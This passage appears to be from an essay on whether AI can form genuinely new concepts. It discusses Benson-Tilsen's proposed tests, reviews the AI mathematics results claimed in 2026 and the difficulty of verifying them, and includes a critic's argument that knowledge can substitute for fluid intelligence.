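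Brute force works best where a computer can generate unlimited practice and check the results, as in chess and much of mathematics. If Tarleton is right, brute force should succeed in these subjects, but its success there doesn't show that it would work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

### What counts as a new concept

Benson-Tilsen's other test is whether AI can produce new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needs them. He said if AI passed, he would think the end was substantially nearer.

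A single new definition wouldn't be enough. He pointed out that a simple script could produce a long list of definitions by filling in a template, such as "a space in which every subset with property A also has property B", and that a few of them would probably be useful. He would have been much more impressed if a language model had been the first to propose one of the standard notions of curvature.

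Benson-Tilsen once suggested removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data and testing whether the model could learn to use the idea from a few examples. A reader replied that a reasoning model, given several problems where the idea applies, would probably notice that the same quantity kept appearing. When Benson-Tilsen looked into the history, he found that physicists had studied angular momentum in detail long before they had the cross product, the operation that now defines it. He called his example underspecified because he was no longer sure which ideas the experiment should remove. He concluded that most concepts develop over a long history, which makes it difficult to say when anyone invented them.

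Another proposal was to give a system the axioms of set theory but no human text. Benson-Tilsen would be very surprised if it reinvented most of the definitions mathematicians use. He was less sure about a single result such as Cantor's theorem (which implies that some infinities are larger than others), because proving it might take few new concepts.

This uncertainty comes from his distinction between the "algebraic" parts of a problem, which someone can work through with existing concepts, and the parts that require new ones. He expects AI to do very impressive things with the algebraic parts. He thinks the hard part for AI is inventing concepts for understanding some material, then treating those concepts as new material and repeating the process. But he admits that he can't reliably tell in advance how algebraic a problem is. This weakens his test, because he could explain any problem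 AI solves by saying that it was more algebraic than it looked.

He has also changed his view slightly. After a conversation with another reader, he wrote that AI might soon show a partial, impoverished kind of concept formation. He would still be surprised if AI formed many concepts as interesting and useful as human ones.

Some critics doubt that Benson-Tilsen's test matters. One argued that creativity is mostly combining existing concepts, and that the best thinkers just have better concepts and search through them more efficiently. Another thought that an AI could become far more capable than people just by skilfully using the concepts already in books, since powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly. If they are right, a system could transform the world even if it failed the test.

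### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI companies announced solutions to many open mathematical problems, often with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

AI models were already producing remarkable mathematical results over the summer. *Brute intelligence*, by benn, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the example "appears like a massive miracle". benn called this kind of work "the industrialization of trying stuff". *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes ten results that OpenAI obtained with an early version of its Astra model, on problems whose main question had seen no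 progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison noted that it hadn't said how many other attempts failed.

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The problem is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the work involved 10,000 AI agents and that a long human research programme had made the result possible.

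The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. OpenAI therefore claimed full solutions to about 6% of the problems it posed, though the model may have solved others that OpenAI did not publish.

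| Claim | Verification by late 2026 | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Tao reviewed it | Found an object that settles a stated problem |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | Lean proof, which doesn't match the written paper | Solved a stated problem |
| 372 problems or groups of results | Lean proofs for 42%; three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised soon after release | Mostly solved stated problems; may have posed some itself |
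| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Experts have the AI's output and can start checking | Solved stated problems |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI hasn't released the 1,147-page proof | Claims to have solved part of a stated problem |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | About 250,000 pages, with conflicting reports on checking | Claims to have solved a stated problem |

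A Lean proof is strong evidence, but only for the statement written in Lean. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes differs from the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

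For the other 58% of the October results, readers have to rely on the written arguments. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to a sign error in one manuscript, on which the other two depended. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. Even if many of the results failed, the number of solved problems would be extraordinary.

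Alpöge made the claim about the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November, after working with Anthropic's Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, repeats a report that researchers verified the proof within days. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician expects human checking to take a long time. A computer might check a formal version quickly, but a person reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish.

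Nearly all of this work answers questions people had already asked, in terms they had already defined. It is very strong evidence that training can produce systems that solve hard problems in ways their makers didn't plan, but it doesn't show that these systems can produce the concepts that make a field possible. According to 72news.ru, Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. A human proof would rest on them too, so her remark is more about who deserves credit than about what Claude can do alone.

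Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model itself had posed some of the questions in the October release. They doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked. Posing these questions would come closer to the test, because choosing a good question is part of what Benson-Tilsen means by original thought, although a new question can still use only old concepts.

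The proofs may also contain new concepts that nobody has noticed. A long proof often needs intermediate definitions, and later mathematicians sometimes find these more useful than the theorem. If, for illustration, one in a hundred of the 372 results introduced a concept that other people went on to use, there would be three or four such concepts, which would be a good output for a human mathematician over many years. Deciding the matter therefore requires reading the proofs as well as counting the solved problems.

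The proofs have been difficult to read. According to 72news.ru, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs come with a summary of what the model tried, so readers can rarely see how it reached its ideas. As with AlphaZero, people may need special methods to extract any concepts that the systems use.

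The mathematician writing for CNA doubts that current AI could have invented compressed sensing, which lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. He writes that the invention took a deep understanding of many areas of mathematics and some new mathematics. It also required asking the right questions, which he believes current models couldn't have done. This is one expert's judgment, not an experimental result, but he is describing the ability that Benson-Tilsen considers missing. Solving a list of famous problems can't show whether AI has this ability, because people have already posed the questions.

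None of these results is relevant to the test about data. OpenAI says the average October result took its ChatGPT Pro service about three hours of computing, but that measures the computing used after training, not how much human writing the model needed to learn from.

### Knowledge in place of intelligence

In a 2026 exchange with Benson-Tilsen, one critic accepted that current language models are fairly weak in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He argued that a very large stock of knowledge can make up for much of this weakness, and that AI systems can hold far more knowledge than any person. He saw three ways they could still become extremely powerful. Fluid intelligence may not be necessary, it may emerge from more training of the present kind, or it may depend on one or two missing ideas. People could find those ideas sooner if vast numbers of AI engineers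 ran their experiments. He added that progress in neural networks has come mostly from tinkering, which those engineers could do.

Benson-Tilsen replied that the systems lack the most important parts of technical thinking, such as exploring a new subject well enough to eventually understand it. He also suggested that their abilities may have risen quickly because developers were using up the available human data. The critic countered that models now improve by training on computer-generated problems.

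Benson-Tilsen admitted that he hadn't considered what would happen if the equivalent of a hundred thousand people with technical PhDs all tried to build AGI, and said it would shorten his timelines substantially. He doubted that AI would bring this about. He thinks language models are less useful than the critic believes, and that the most important work would still have to wait for human thought.

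The mathematics of 2026 fits the critic's view that knowledge and computing power can achieve a great deal without much fluid intelligence. His third route also requires people and AI engineers to recognise a good new idea about intelligence. Experiments can show whether such an idea improves a model's scores, but no tool can check whether it is the missing idea in the way that Lean can check a proof.
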